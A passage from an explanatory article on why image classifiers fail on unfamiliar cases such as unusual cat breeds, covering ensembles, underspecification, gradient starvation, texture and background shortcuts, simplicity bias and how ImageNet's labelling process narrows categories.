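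In another test, Allen-Zhu and Li removed features by hand. ResNet-28-2 has three blocks of layers, and the first turns each picture into 32 channels, each holding the responses of one filter. They froze this block and trained new upper layers on either all 32 channels or only four. With four channels, the accuracy of single networks fell from 76.1% to 70.8%. But an ensemble of eight networks, each with its own four channels, scored 78.8%, close to the 80.3% of an ensemble whose members had every channel. With a network twice as wide, removing seven-eighths of the channels lowered the accuracy of single networks by 2.2 points and that of the ensemble by 0.4.

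So a small part of the representation is often enough to identify an object, and different parts complement one another. The test does not show that the channels correspond to separate signs such as ears and muzzles. Heat maps showing that ten networks relied on different parts of the same cars are better evidence on that point.

### Objections and later tests

The proof covers a network with two layers, not 28 or 50. It also uses invented data in which each category has two features that do not overlap, whereas real cats have more features, which partly overlap. The experiments show that deep networks behave much as the theory predicts, but other theories may predict the same behaviour.

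*Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (2023) instead attributes the poor results of joint training to ensemble members that can appear to differ from one another without being usefully diverse. The 68.9% for joint training therefore only weakly supports the multi-view theory.

There is stronger evidence that separate training runs produce different features. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) found that networks with different starting weights tend to reach different solutions. Zhang and Bottou (2022), in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, tested whether the differences are useful. They trained ten ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with different seeds and joined their representations into one list. They then froze the networks and trained a new last layer to predict either ImageNet's own labels or the species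 in iNaturalist.

| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 75.6% | 37.9% |
| One network four times as wide | 78.5% | 38.7% |
| Ten ResNet-50s, separately trained | 78.4% | 49.7% |

On ImageNet, ten separately trained networks did no better than a single wide network with more weights than all ten together, but on iNaturalist they were 11 points ahead. So the features that one training run leaves out add little on familiar labels but can matter a great deal on new ones. When Zhang and Bottou trained several networks jointly, one of them contributed nearly all of the combined performance.

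Zhang and Bottou's results also suggest that a network can learn a feature and later lose it, rather than never learning it. In a separate test of recognising new kinds of object from a few examples, five snapshots of one network, taken at intervals during a single training run, did about as well together as five separately trained networks. One likely cause of the loss is weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks all weights slightly at every step and so tends to remove features that duplicate others. A network trained on CIFAR-10 with weight decay scored 94.9% on that dataset, but only 29.2% on CIFAR-100 after Zhang and Bottou gave it a new last layer for the task. Without weight decay, the figures were 91.4% and 49.7%.

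In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) repeated the comparison with smaller networks and smaller pictures. Ten networks trained on ImageNet with different seeds reached 29.8% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with a new last layer, against 25.1% for one network four times as wide. Accuracy rose to 35.7% when Yunis penalised each new network for representing pictures in the same way as earlier ones. Ten random seeds therefore evidently leave useful features unlearned on real pictures, although they would almost certainly find both features in the two-feature example.

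This works only if the networks are fully separate. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) examined a kind of ensemble that saves computation by sharing most weights among its members. On handwritten digits, the members behaved almost like one network, while separately trained networks often disagreed.

An ensemble also does not correct mistakes that all its members make. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports that ensembles improved accuracy only on cases where equally accurate models disagreed. In a set of X-rays, the models consistently mislabelled some images. If every network in an ensemble fails to recognise Sphynx cats, averaging their outputs will not help.

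### Equal test scores, different mistakes

In the worked example, a network that relies on ears and one that relies on muzzles both score 90% on new pictures. But on pictures of only Scottish Folds, the ears network would recognise none of the cats and the muzzle network all of them.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call the problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many different networks that do equally well on held-out pictures from the same source as the training set. Those networks may differ widely on other pictures.

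To measure the effect, the researchers trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet that differed only in their random seed. They tested the networks on ordinary pictures, digitally altered copies and ObjectNet, a collection of pictures of familiar objects in varied positions and settings. The last column gives the standard deviation, which measures how much the 50 networks' results varied.

| Test pictures | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
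|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, unaltered | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Contrast altered | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Brightness altered | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The networks' accuracy varied over 20 times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones, and a network's ImageNet score hardly predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones. The networks had similar overall accuracy on ObjectNet but made different mistakes. On average, two networks gave different labels to 51% of the ObjectNet pictures, compared with 25% of ImageNet pictures of the same kinds of object. Part of that increase is unsurprising, because two networks that are both wrong can easily give different wrong labels.

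Pretraining reduced the disagreement but did not remove it. D'Amour and colleagues took one network pretrained on a much larger collection and trained 30 copies of it separately on ImageNet. Pairs of the resulting networks disagreed on 6% of all ImageNet pictures and 25% of ObjectNet pictures.

None of these tests left subtypes out of the training data, so they do not show how much networks trained from different random seeds differ on unfamiliar breeds. The nearly equal drops in Su and colleagues' two training runs do not show this either, because two networks with the same average accuracy can miss different animals.

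D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a flaw in the training data that affects every network trained on it. If a misleading feature predicts the training labels better than any other feature, retraining with a new random seed is unlikely to help.

### When one feature starves another

A strong feature can keep a network from learning a weaker one whatever the seed. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. Suppose that every cat picture shows pointed ears, that a fraction λ of them also show a ringed tail, and that no dog picture shows either. Training stops when the network gives every cat picture a probability of at least 1 − δ. The paper proves, for a small network and simplified data, that the probability of "cat" for a picture with only a ringed tail is then at most

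$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\lambda \log\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\right)}}$$

If 10% of the cats have ringed tails and training stops at 99.99%, this limit is 72%. If only 1% have them, it is 52%, barely better than chance, even though a ringed tail is a perfect sign of a cat in these pictures. This happens because the gradient shrinks, as in the multi-view theory. The network learns the ears faster because they appear in every cat picture, and then little error is left for it to learn from the ringed tails.

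In another experiment from the same paper, researchers took pictures of real cats and dogs, darkened every cat picture and brightened every dog picture, then trained a network to tell the animals apart. It correctly labelled 100% of new pictures altered in the same way, but only 43.2% of unaltered ones, which is worse than guessing. The whiskers, ears and snouts were still in the training pictures, but brightness alone could bring the loss close to zero.

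Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave the effect a general definition. Let s_i be the strength of feature i in the training data and z_j* the network's response to feature j at the end of training. Feature i starves feature j if

$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0$$

Making one of two features stronger leaves the trained network less responsive to the other. "Gradient Starvation: A Learning Proclivity in Neural Networks" proves this for a linearised network with two labels and two features of unequal strength that sometimes occur in the same pictures.

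Pezeshki and colleagues also tried to reverse the effect by adding a penalty on large label scores, which in their analysis stops the growth of one feature from holding back another. One test used photographs of celebrities labelled as blond or dark-haired, and blond men made up only 0.85% of the training set. An ordinary network was right 94.6% of the time overall but only 40.4% of the time on its worst group, blond men. With a version of the penalty, these figures became 91.6% and 83.2%. The training pictures contained enough information to recognise blond men, but ordinary training had left much of it unused. The researchers had to tune four settings of the penalty for this task, so the result is weaker evidence than the figures suggest.

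Gradient starvation can help when new pictures resemble the training pictures, because ignoring weak features can keep a network from learning accidental details, as Pezeshki and colleagues point out. It does harm when the strong feature is missing or misleading, as brightness was in the unaltered pictures of cats and dogs.

The two theories differ over the role of chance. The linearised network in the starvation proof has a single best solution, so every seed leads to the same neglected feature. In the multi-view theory, the features are close enough in strength that the starting weights determine which ones a network learns, so networks trained from different seeds can learn features that the others miss. Real categories probably contain both kinds of feature. Ten networks may divide evenly between ears and muzzles, but all ten are likely to rely on brightness if every cat is dark. Yunis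 describes an extreme case in which each training picture paired a simple handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or a truck. Both halves predicted the label perfectly, but the networks ignored the photographs, and combining the networks into an ensemble did not help.

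## Why do networks rely on texture and background?

Networks relied on handwritten digits instead of photographs of cars and trucks because the digits were far easier to learn. Ordinary photographs also contain easy features. A tabby's coat is a repeating pattern that looks much the same from any angle, and people tend to photograph their cats indoors. A network that has learned to detect striped fur and sofas can label most of its training pictures correctly but fail to recognise a hairless cat in a field.

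Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call this shortcut learning. They define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as real-world use. Shortcuts differ from memorised details, such as the pattern of one particular carpet, because they still work on new pictures from the same source. A sofa, for example, still predicts "cat" in those pictures, so an ordinary test score cannot reveal that it is a shortcut. It fails only when the source changes, while the features people meant the network to learn, such as the animal's shape, still work.

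### A cat with an elephant's skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures in which shape and texture match different labels. Convolutional neural networks (CNNs), such as ResNet-50, are built from sliding filters. The researchers started with 160 photographs of objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 broad categories, and 48 pictures of textures, such as a patch of elephant skin. They kept only originals that all four of their networks labelled correctly.

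They then merged objects with textures by style transfer, which adjusts the pixels of a new picture until an image network responds to it in two ways at once. The responses at each position must resemble those to the cat photograph, which preserves the outline. Meanwhile, a set of totals must match those of the elephant skin. If F_ip is the response of filter i at position p, the totals are

$$G_{ij} = \sum_p F_{ip}\,F_{jp}$$

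Each total measures how strongly two patterns occur together. Because it is summed over positions, it doesn't show where they occur, so it captures a texture but not its layout.

ResNet-50 gave the original cat photograph a 71.1% probability of being a "tabby". For the same cat with elephant skin, the network's top three labels were Indian elephant (63.9%), indri, which is a lemur (26.4%), and black swan (9.6%). That left about 0.1% for the other 997 labels, including all the cat labels.

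The researchers made 1,280 such pictures and showed people each one for 300 milliseconds. The table gives shape answers as a share of all answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

| Observer | Answers that followed shape |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

Both people and networks also gave many answers that matched neither, because style transfer often produced pictures that were hard to recognise at all.

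The training pictures explain much of the networks' reliance on texture and background. Geirhos and colleagues tested a modified ResNet-50 that can respond only to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to contain the outline of anything large. The right label was among its five best guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. A network can evidently do fairly well on ImageNet without learning outlines.

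The researchers repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. The small-patch network scored only 10.0% on the repainted pictures, while an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on them reached 79.0%. That ResNet-50 also followed shape in 81% of its answers on the conflict pictures, up from 22%. The same design can therefore learn to use shape when texture doesn't predict the label. The network trained on repainted pictures also transferred better, scoring 82.6% on normal ImageNet pictures, whereas one trained on normal pictures scored 16.4% on repainted ones.

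### Does the test measure texture?

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) argues that the conflict pictures exaggerated the contrast between people and networks. Style transfer carried over colours and fragments of outline along with the texture. It also covered the background with texture, so a network that adds up evidence from every position received more evidence for the elephant than for the cat. And people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

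In their own experiment, they weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To break up shape, they cut each picture into a grid of squares and shuffled them. A 3 by 3 grid destroys the overall outline but leaves many parts intact, while a 6 by 6 grid breaks up the parts as well. To weaken texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges. The figures below show accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of each observer's accuracy on the originals.

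| Observer | Outline broken | Parts broken | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| CLIP, a vision-language model | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Shuffled squares keep their texture, yet the basic ResNet-50 lost almost three-quarters of its accuracy when the squares were small. This is strong evidence that the network needs more than texture, although shuffling also creates edges between squares that no real photograph contains. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network relies mainly on local shape, meaning the shape of small parts rather than the whole outline. Their evidence that texture matters little is weaker. By their measurements, the smoothing filter removed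 only about half of the texture, so the 79.5% does not show how the network would do without any texture.

The dispute matters less for a cat detector than the two titles suggest, because the detector may miss some breeds either way. If it depends on fur, it may miss a breed with unusual fur, and if it depends on small parts, it may miss a breed with unusual ears.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that people often disagree about which texture a conflict picture contains. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, people scored 0.29 for the textures in the old pictures and 0.80 for those in a new set, in which each picture isolates a single cue. The researchers also object to the old test's scoring, because a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same shape score as one that recognises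 80% and 20%.

Their replacement looks at where the right answer ranks among all of a network's labels. An answer in first place earns 1, in second place 1/2 and in hundredth place 1/100. Averaging these over the pictures gives a sensitivity S for each cue, and the preference for texture is

$$\frac{S_{\text{texture}}}{S_{\text{shape}} + S_{\text{texture}}}$$

ResNet-50 scores 0.49 on this measure, which is almost no preference, compared with 0.77 on the old test. But the new pictures measure how well a network can use each cue alone, and a network could use both equally well and still follow texture whenever they disagree. Kim and colleagues also found that, among ResNet-50s trained in different ways, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to be more sensitive to both cues, which suggests that a network doesn't have to become less sensitive to one cue to become more sensitive to the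 other.

The old shape score also depends on how sharp the pictures are. Imagen, a picture generator also used as a classifier, follows shape in 99% of its answers, slightly more than people do. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) traced this largely to a step that shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine texture. They also tested OpenCLIP, a vision-language model that follows shape in 60% of its answers on unblurred pictures, and its score rose steadily as they blurred the pictures more. A network can therefore score higher because its input is less sharp, without any change in what it has learned.

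### Where newer models stand

Networks trained on labels alone still tend to follow texture. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports this for standard networks on small conflict pictures, and finds that text guidance during training shifts them markedly towards shape. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) also finds that traditional CNNs lean towards texture, but the balance varies greatly between kinds of object, so an average over 16 categories may be a poor guide to cats. On the isolated cues of Kim and colleagues, both OpenCLIP and DINOv2, a large network trained without labels, lean towards shape.

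A model that prefers shape may still need other cues to recognise an object. *BareBones* (2026) tested whether several commercial models from 2025 could name what a picture showed, first in full colour and then as a silhouette. Scores fell from 79.0% to 49.5% for GPT-4.1 and from 78.2% to 23.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only from 65.1% to 53.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A silhouette removes colour and every line inside the outline as well as texture, so the loss of texture cannot explain the whole drop.

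*Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) tested a related preference in downloadable vision-language models. Its test images combined the coarse, blurred content of one object with the fine detail of another. People named the object shown in fine detail 20.5% of the time, while four models from the Gemma, InternVL and Qwen families did so 40% to 58% of the time. Fine detail includes sharp outlines as well as texture, so the test does not measure texture bias specifically, but it shows that current models still weigh coarse content and fine detail differently from people.

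### Animals at unfamiliar sites

Background is easier to separate from the animal than texture is. Motion-triggered cameras, called camera traps, provide a natural test because each one photographs the same bushes and rocks for months.

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained a network on pictures of animals, including domestic cats and bobcats, from some camera sites. The network mislabelled about 19% of new pictures from those sites and about 41% from unfamiliar ones. When the researchers cropped the pictures to the animals, removing most of the scenery, the error rates fell to about 8% and 20%. Errors were still more than twice as common at unfamiliar sites. Scenery is probably only part of the problem, since lighting, distance and camera angle also differ between sites.

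Hockerts, Stewart and colleagues (2026), in *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty*, describe failure in new surroundings as still a common problem. They cite a 2025 case in which a model for British mammals did substantially worse than expected on another team's pictures. As a possible remedy, they tested keeping pictures in the training set even when volunteers had disagreed about the labels. These pictures are often dark or show a partly hidden animal, so they might teach a network to cope with unusual conditions.

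Including them improved accuracy within a collection, but it did not help when the researchers trained a network on pictures from the Serengeti in Tanzania and then continued its training on pictures from Kenya. Every network in that comparison was trained on some Kenyan pictures, so the result does not measure accuracy at completely new sites.

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of backgrounds more directly. They cut objects out of ImageNet pictures and tested networks on the backgrounds alone, the objects alone and the objects pasted onto other backgrounds. The networks could label many pictures from the background alone. When the researchers searched for the most misleading background for each object, networks mislabelled up to 87.5% of the objects they could otherwise recognise. Randomly chosen backgrounds caused fewer errors. More accurate networks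 tended to depend less on backgrounds.

Networks seem most likely to rely on background for labels with few training pictures. A few pictures of the same thing often share a setting, which makes the setting look like a reliable sign of the label. In *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one network on equal numbers of pictures per label and another on very unequal numbers. They compared heat maps of the picture regions that contributed to each answer.

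The two networks' maps were similar for common labels but differed sharply for rare ones. For example, a network trained on few pictures of speedboats responded mainly to the ocean. This is indirect evidence about backgrounds, because the comparison uses the evenly trained network as the standard. But it suggests that a detector trained on only a handful of Sphynx pictures, all from one living room, might learn to recognise the room instead of the cat.

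Newer models also have trouble prioritising the object in front. Gavrikov and colleagues overlapped pictures of two objects and asked which label fitted best. People named the object in front 59.5% of the time, and the four models 52% to 55%. Explicitly asking for the foreground object raised one model's figure to 76% but left two at about 55%. The test shows how hard the preference is to change with words, but it doesn't measure how often scenery misleads a model, because the background was a second object.

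### Why the easier feature wins

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) counts a feature as simpler if a boundary needs fewer straight pieces to separate the labels using that feature. If every cat picture is dark and every dog picture is bright, brightness needs only one piece, while a feature on which cats and dogs alternate in bands needs several.

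The pictures of digits with cars and trucks come from this work. Accuracy fell to the level of guessing when the researchers shuffled the digits among the test pictures, but hardly changed when they shuffled the vehicles. Networks also relied on the simpler feature when it was less reliable. This tendency, which the researchers call simplicity bias, can therefore lower accuracy even on pictures from the same source as the training set.

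LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved how this happens in a small network. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the name of the usual training procedure. Each example in their model is a list of d numbers, all either +1 or −1, and the label is

$$y = -x_1 x_2$$

The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule known as exclusive-or, or XOR. Neither number alone predicts the label, so the network has to learn the combination. The third number, x₃, is the shortcut, which equals the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples. The other numbers are noise.

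The shortcut, x₃, has an advantage from the first step of training. The product of the label and x₃ averages 1 − 2λ over all examples, or 0.98 if one example in 100 is an exception. The product of the label and either x₁ or x₂ averages zero. The network can also use the shortcut with a straight-line boundary, which cannot separate the labels by the XOR of x₁ and x₂.

LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that, as d grows, the network's accuracy approaches 100% on examples that follow the shortcut and 0% on those that break it. This happens even when the network has enough training examples to learn XOR if the shortcut were absent. The proof requires exceptions to become rarer as d grows, with λ falling faster than 1/log d.

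Training goes through three phases:

- **Alignment.** Each unit in the network has an incoming weight on the shortcut and an outgoing weight that pushes the answer up or down. Within a very short time, the signs of the two weights match in every unit, so each unit pushes the answer in the direction of the shortcut.
- **Rapid growth.** The shortcut weights now grow by a roughly constant proportion at each step. The XOR feature also grows, but the shortcut has a head start of roughly the square root of d, or about 100 if d is 10,000. By the end of this phase, the network's answers depend entirely on the shortcut.
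- **Suppression.** The network is now confident about most examples, so their gradients shrink, as they do for any easy picture. The shortcut weights grow more slowly, and the XOR feature almost stops growing. This phase takes up most of the training.

The mathematics of the last phase also shows what could end it. Let ψ be the network's confidence in an answer that follows the shortcut. Ordinary examples, a share of 1 − λ, still push the shortcut weight w up in proportion to the remaining error, 1 − ψ. Exceptions, a share of λ, push it down in proportion to ψ, because the network is confidently wrong about them. The change at each step is therefore proportional to

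$$w\,\big[(1-\lambda)(1-\psi) - \lambda\psi\big] = w\,(1 - \lambda - \psi)$$

Growth stops when ψ reaches 1 − λ, where the network's confidence in the shortcut matches the shortcut's reliability. If exceptions are common enough for training to reach that point, their errors no longer shrink, and the network can reduce them only by learning XOR.

LaBonte and Muthukumar have no full proof for this case. In simulations with 100 numbers per example and a sufficient share of exceptions, some of the network's ten units did pick up XOR later in training. Other units kept the shortcut, so the network added the better feature without forgetting the easy one. For a single idealised unit, the researchers also derived how long this takes. The XOR feature grows at the rate

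$$R = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

The table applies their formula to an XOR feature that starts at a strength of 0.001. Time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size.

| Share of exceptions | Growth rate of the XOR feature | Time until it overtakes the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.40 | 18 |
| 1% | 0.091 | 84 |
| 0.1% | 0.014 | 571 |

These numbers show why a few exceptions may not be enough to correct the shortcut, though they are not forecasts for real photographs, which contain far more than two useful features. If one cat in a thousand is away from the sofa, the collection contains the information the network needs, but training may end long before the network has used it.

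### Do networks later abandon a shortcut?

Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, propose that weight decay, the gradual shrinking of all weights during training, eventually drives shortcuts out. On their account, a shortcut requires a few very large weights, whereas a solution built on many real features can manage with smaller ones, so the steady shrinking favours the second. If V is the sum of the squared weights in each solution and γ is the rate of shrinking, the delay before the change is proportional to

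$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{V_{\text{shortcut}}}{V_{\text{real features}}}$$

To test this, they added coloured borders to CIFAR-10 pictures, with one colour for each of the ten labels. They varied how often the border colour matched the label in training, then tested the network on pictures without borders.

| Training pictures with the right border colour | Accuracy without borders |
|---|---|
| 50% | 78.2% |
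| 80% | 74.8% |
| 95% | 58.5% |
| 100% | 10.2% |

The network did no better than guessing when the shortcut held for every image. With exceptions in 5% of images, it learned a good deal about the objects themselves, which fits the XOR analysis.

The evidence that weight decay is the cause is much weaker. The paper assumes in one passage that shortcut solutions have larger weights and in another that they have smaller ones. Its small network did best on images without borders when weight decay was weak (58% to 69%), not at the intermediate settings that should have favoured real features (55% to 58%), although a larger network, ResNet-18, did do best at an intermediate setting. The predicted link between the strength of weight decay and the length of the delay did not appear on CIFAR-10, and no setting helped on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with misleading backgrounds. Zhang and Bottou's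 finding that weight decay can remove useful features also casts doubt on this explanation. For now, the share of exceptions explains these results better than the size of the weights does.

### Predictive features that people cannot see

Calling a feature a shortcut assumes that people know which features belong to a category. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) challenged that assumption by studying adversarial examples, which are pictures with changes too small for people to notice that still make a network give a wrong answer. The paper argued that these changes alter faint patterns that really do predict the label, whereas many researchers had treated adversarial examples as a malfunction.

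Suppose there are two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, and f(x) is the strength of a feature in picture x. The feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is also fragile, or "non-robust" in their terms, if the worst small change δ to each picture destroys that agreement:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] > 0 \quad\text{but}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \le 0$$

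Here 𝔼 stands for the average over all pictures.

To find out whether such features exist, the researchers imperceptibly altered a picture of, for example, a dog until an existing network labelled it "cat", then changed its label to "cat". They did this for a whole training set, choosing each new label at random, so almost every picture looked mislabelled to a person. They then trained a new network on this set alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures.

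The new network learned to recognise cats from pictures that, to a person, mostly showed other things. It scored 63.3% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, and 87.9% on a selection of ImageNet with nine broad categories, including cats.

In a stricter version, the researchers gave all pictures of one category the same wrong label, so that every dog, for example, was labelled a cat. A network that learned only the visible features would therefore mistake ordinary dogs for cats. The new networks still scored 43.7% and 64.4%, which they could not have done unless the invisible patterns also occurred in ordinary pictures.

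A network that uses these patterns is doing what it was trained to do, because they help predict the labels in its data. The test pictures came from the same collections as the training pictures, however, so the experiment does not show that the patterns hold for a new camera or an unseen breed. Like the sofa, they may stop predicting "cat" when the pictures come from a different source. They are harder to deal with, because a person can look through a collection for sofas but not for invisible patterns.

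### From a shortcut to a missed cat

A shortcut can make a detector accept things that are not cats and reject real cats that lack the usual cue. A simplified detector shows how. Let a be 1 if the picture contains a cat's body and 0 otherwise, and let b be 1 if the setting is a living room. Suppose that training has produced the score

$$z = 2a + 3b - 2.5$$

With only two labels, softmax turns this score into a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and the detector answers "cat" above 50%.

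| Picture | Score | Probability of "cat" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat in a living room | 2.5 | 92% | Cat |
| Cat in the snow | −0.5 | 38% | Not a cat |
| Living room without a cat | 0.5 | 62% | Cat |
| Snow without a cat | −2.5 | 8% | Not a cat |

This detector has learned something about the animal itself, since a cat's body adds 2 to the score, but that alone is not enough for it to accept the cat in the snow. If 95% of the cats in the test set are in living rooms, its recall is 95%, and the result barely shows that it misses every cat outdoors. The problem can get worse when the classifier has more labels to choose from, because snow may also raise the score for "lynx".

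A detector could use fur as a cue for cats, just as it could use the living room. A Sphynx has a cat's body but bare, wrinkled skin, so it is perhaps the real breed closest to the cat with an elephant's skin. None of the texture experiments tested Sphynxes, but a detector that gives fur enough weight would reject them in the same way.

Changing the threshold does not solve the problem. The living room without a cat scores higher than the cat in the snow, so any threshold low enough to accept the cat also accepts the living room. The weights have to change, which requires training on more images of cats outdoors and more images of living rooms without cats.

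## How do the training pictures decide which cats are recognised?

A network can learn that cats go outdoors only if its training set includes pictures of outdoor cats. The people who build the training set narrow the category before training starts, because they decide what to search for and which results to keep, and each decision leaves some cats out.

### From search query to label

*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) describes how the ImageNet team chose its pictures. For each label, the team typed the WordNet synonyms into several search engines, in several languages. They also searched with the name of the parent category added, so the searches for "whippet" included "whippet dog". The label they were searching for became the proposed label of every picture that came back.

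Paid online workers then saw the label's definition, links to Wikipedia and a grid of candidate pictures, and selected every picture that contained an object of that kind. The team kept the pictures that a convincing majority had selected. The workers did not know what the other labels were and could not suggest a better label.

Cats can be excluded at both the search and the vote. A search for "Persian cat" is unlikely to return a Sphynx, and there was no reason to search for a Sphynx under any of the contest's 1,000 labels. An odd-looking Persian may appear in the search results but be rejected in the vote. The team told workers to ignore clutter and accept partly hidden objects, but the vote may still have favoured tidy pictures.

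The vote was also a weak check on wrong labels, because a worker who sees one plausible label and no alternatives tends to accept it. Tsipras and colleagues asked people to relabel 10,000 of the validation pictures and found that 2,156 contained objects from two or more labels. In 650 of those, most people chose a main object other than the one in the ImageNet label. Networks still gave the ImageNet label for these pictures much more often than if they had picked one of the objects at random. For example, they label a soldier in a spiked helmet as the helmet, although people consider the uniform more prominent. The networks have evidently learned how pictures in this collection tend to be labelled, as well as what the objects look like.

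### A collection chosen by caption

Shirali and Hardt (2023), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, tested whether ImageNet's selection process made its pictures too alike. They built a second collection for the same labels, called LAIONet, without looking at the pictures. They drew it from LAION-400M, a set of 400 million captioned pictures from web pages, and kept a picture if its caption contained one of the label's names and was close in meaning to the label's definition. The second condition keeps pictures of the sports brand Puma, for instance, out of the cougar pictures. After further filtering, LAIONet had 822,000 pictures for 915 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels.

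To measure variety, they compared the representations that the vision-language model CLIP produces for pairs of pictures with the same label. For two representations u and v, the cosine similarity is

$$\frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. For almost two-thirds of the labels, the average similarity between pictures was significantly lower in LAIONet than in ImageNet, so LAIONet's pictures for those labels were more varied.

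Networks trained on ImageNet were 5 to 12 percentage points less accurate on LAIONet than on ImageNet, and they did worst on the labels where LAIONet was more varied. The LAIONet pictures were apparently no harder in themselves, because CLIP's accuracy differed by only about 2% between the two collections. But CLIP may have had an advantage, since Shirali and Hardt also used it to compare captions with definitions. When they used a separate language model for that step, the ImageNet networks' accuracy fell by 10 to 15 points.

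Their explanation is that a caption is an information bottleneck. Suppose many people post pictures captioned "my Persian cat". A program that reads only the captions can't tell a cat posing on a cushion from one disappearing behind a sofa, so it takes both in the proportions in which people post them. A worker who sees the pictures can prefer the first. In symbols, selection by caption alone gives

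$$p(\text{picture} \mid \text{caption},\ \text{selected}) = p(\text{picture} \mid \text{caption})$$

and this equality can fail once the person or program selecting also looks at the picture.

Shirali and Hardt checked the explanation with ImageNetV2, a later attempt to repeat ImageNet's collection process. In its three versions, an average of 73%, 85% or 93% of workers had selected each picture. The version with the least agreement was the most varied and the closest to LAIONet, and stricter voting made the pictures more like ImageNet's. In another test, they took the original captions of ImageNet pictures and, for each one, found the LAION picture with the most similar caption. These pictures were more varied than ImageNet's for almost 70% of the labels.

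This is good evidence that choosing pictures by looking at them reduced their variety, although the search engines may have contributed as well as the workers. Selecting by caption, however, misses every cat whose owner wrote only the cat's name. LAIONet reuses ImageNet's labels, so it also has no label for the Sphynx. The drop of 5 to 12 points on LAIONet reflects a lack of variety within labels, and is much smaller than the drop of about 30 points on unseen subtypes.

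### Tigers among the tiger cats

A collection can also include animals that don't belong. WordNet has two entries for "tiger cat", one for a domestic cat with a striped coat and one for a wild cat of Central and South America. ImageNet's label refers to the domestic cat, but an image search for "tiger cat" can return pictures of both.

Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, used OpenCLIP to relabel the training pictures for three of ImageNet's labels. Each column below shows how OpenCLIP labelled the pictures that ImageNet files under one label:

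| OpenCLIP's answer | Filed under "tabby" | Filed under "tiger cat" | Filed under "tiger" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabby | 76.4% | 57.2% | 0.1% |
| Tiger cat | 8.5% | 6.9% | 0% |
| Tiger | 0% | 23.8% | 99.2% |
| Something else | 15.1% | 12.1% | 0.7% |

OpenCLIP makes mistakes too, but its labels matched ImageNet's for 99.2% of the "tiger" pictures, and it labelled none of the "tabby" pictures as tigers. Kisel and colleagues therefore consider 23.8% a fair estimate of the share of "tiger cat" pictures that show real tigers. If the label has 1,300 training pictures, about 310 show tigers.

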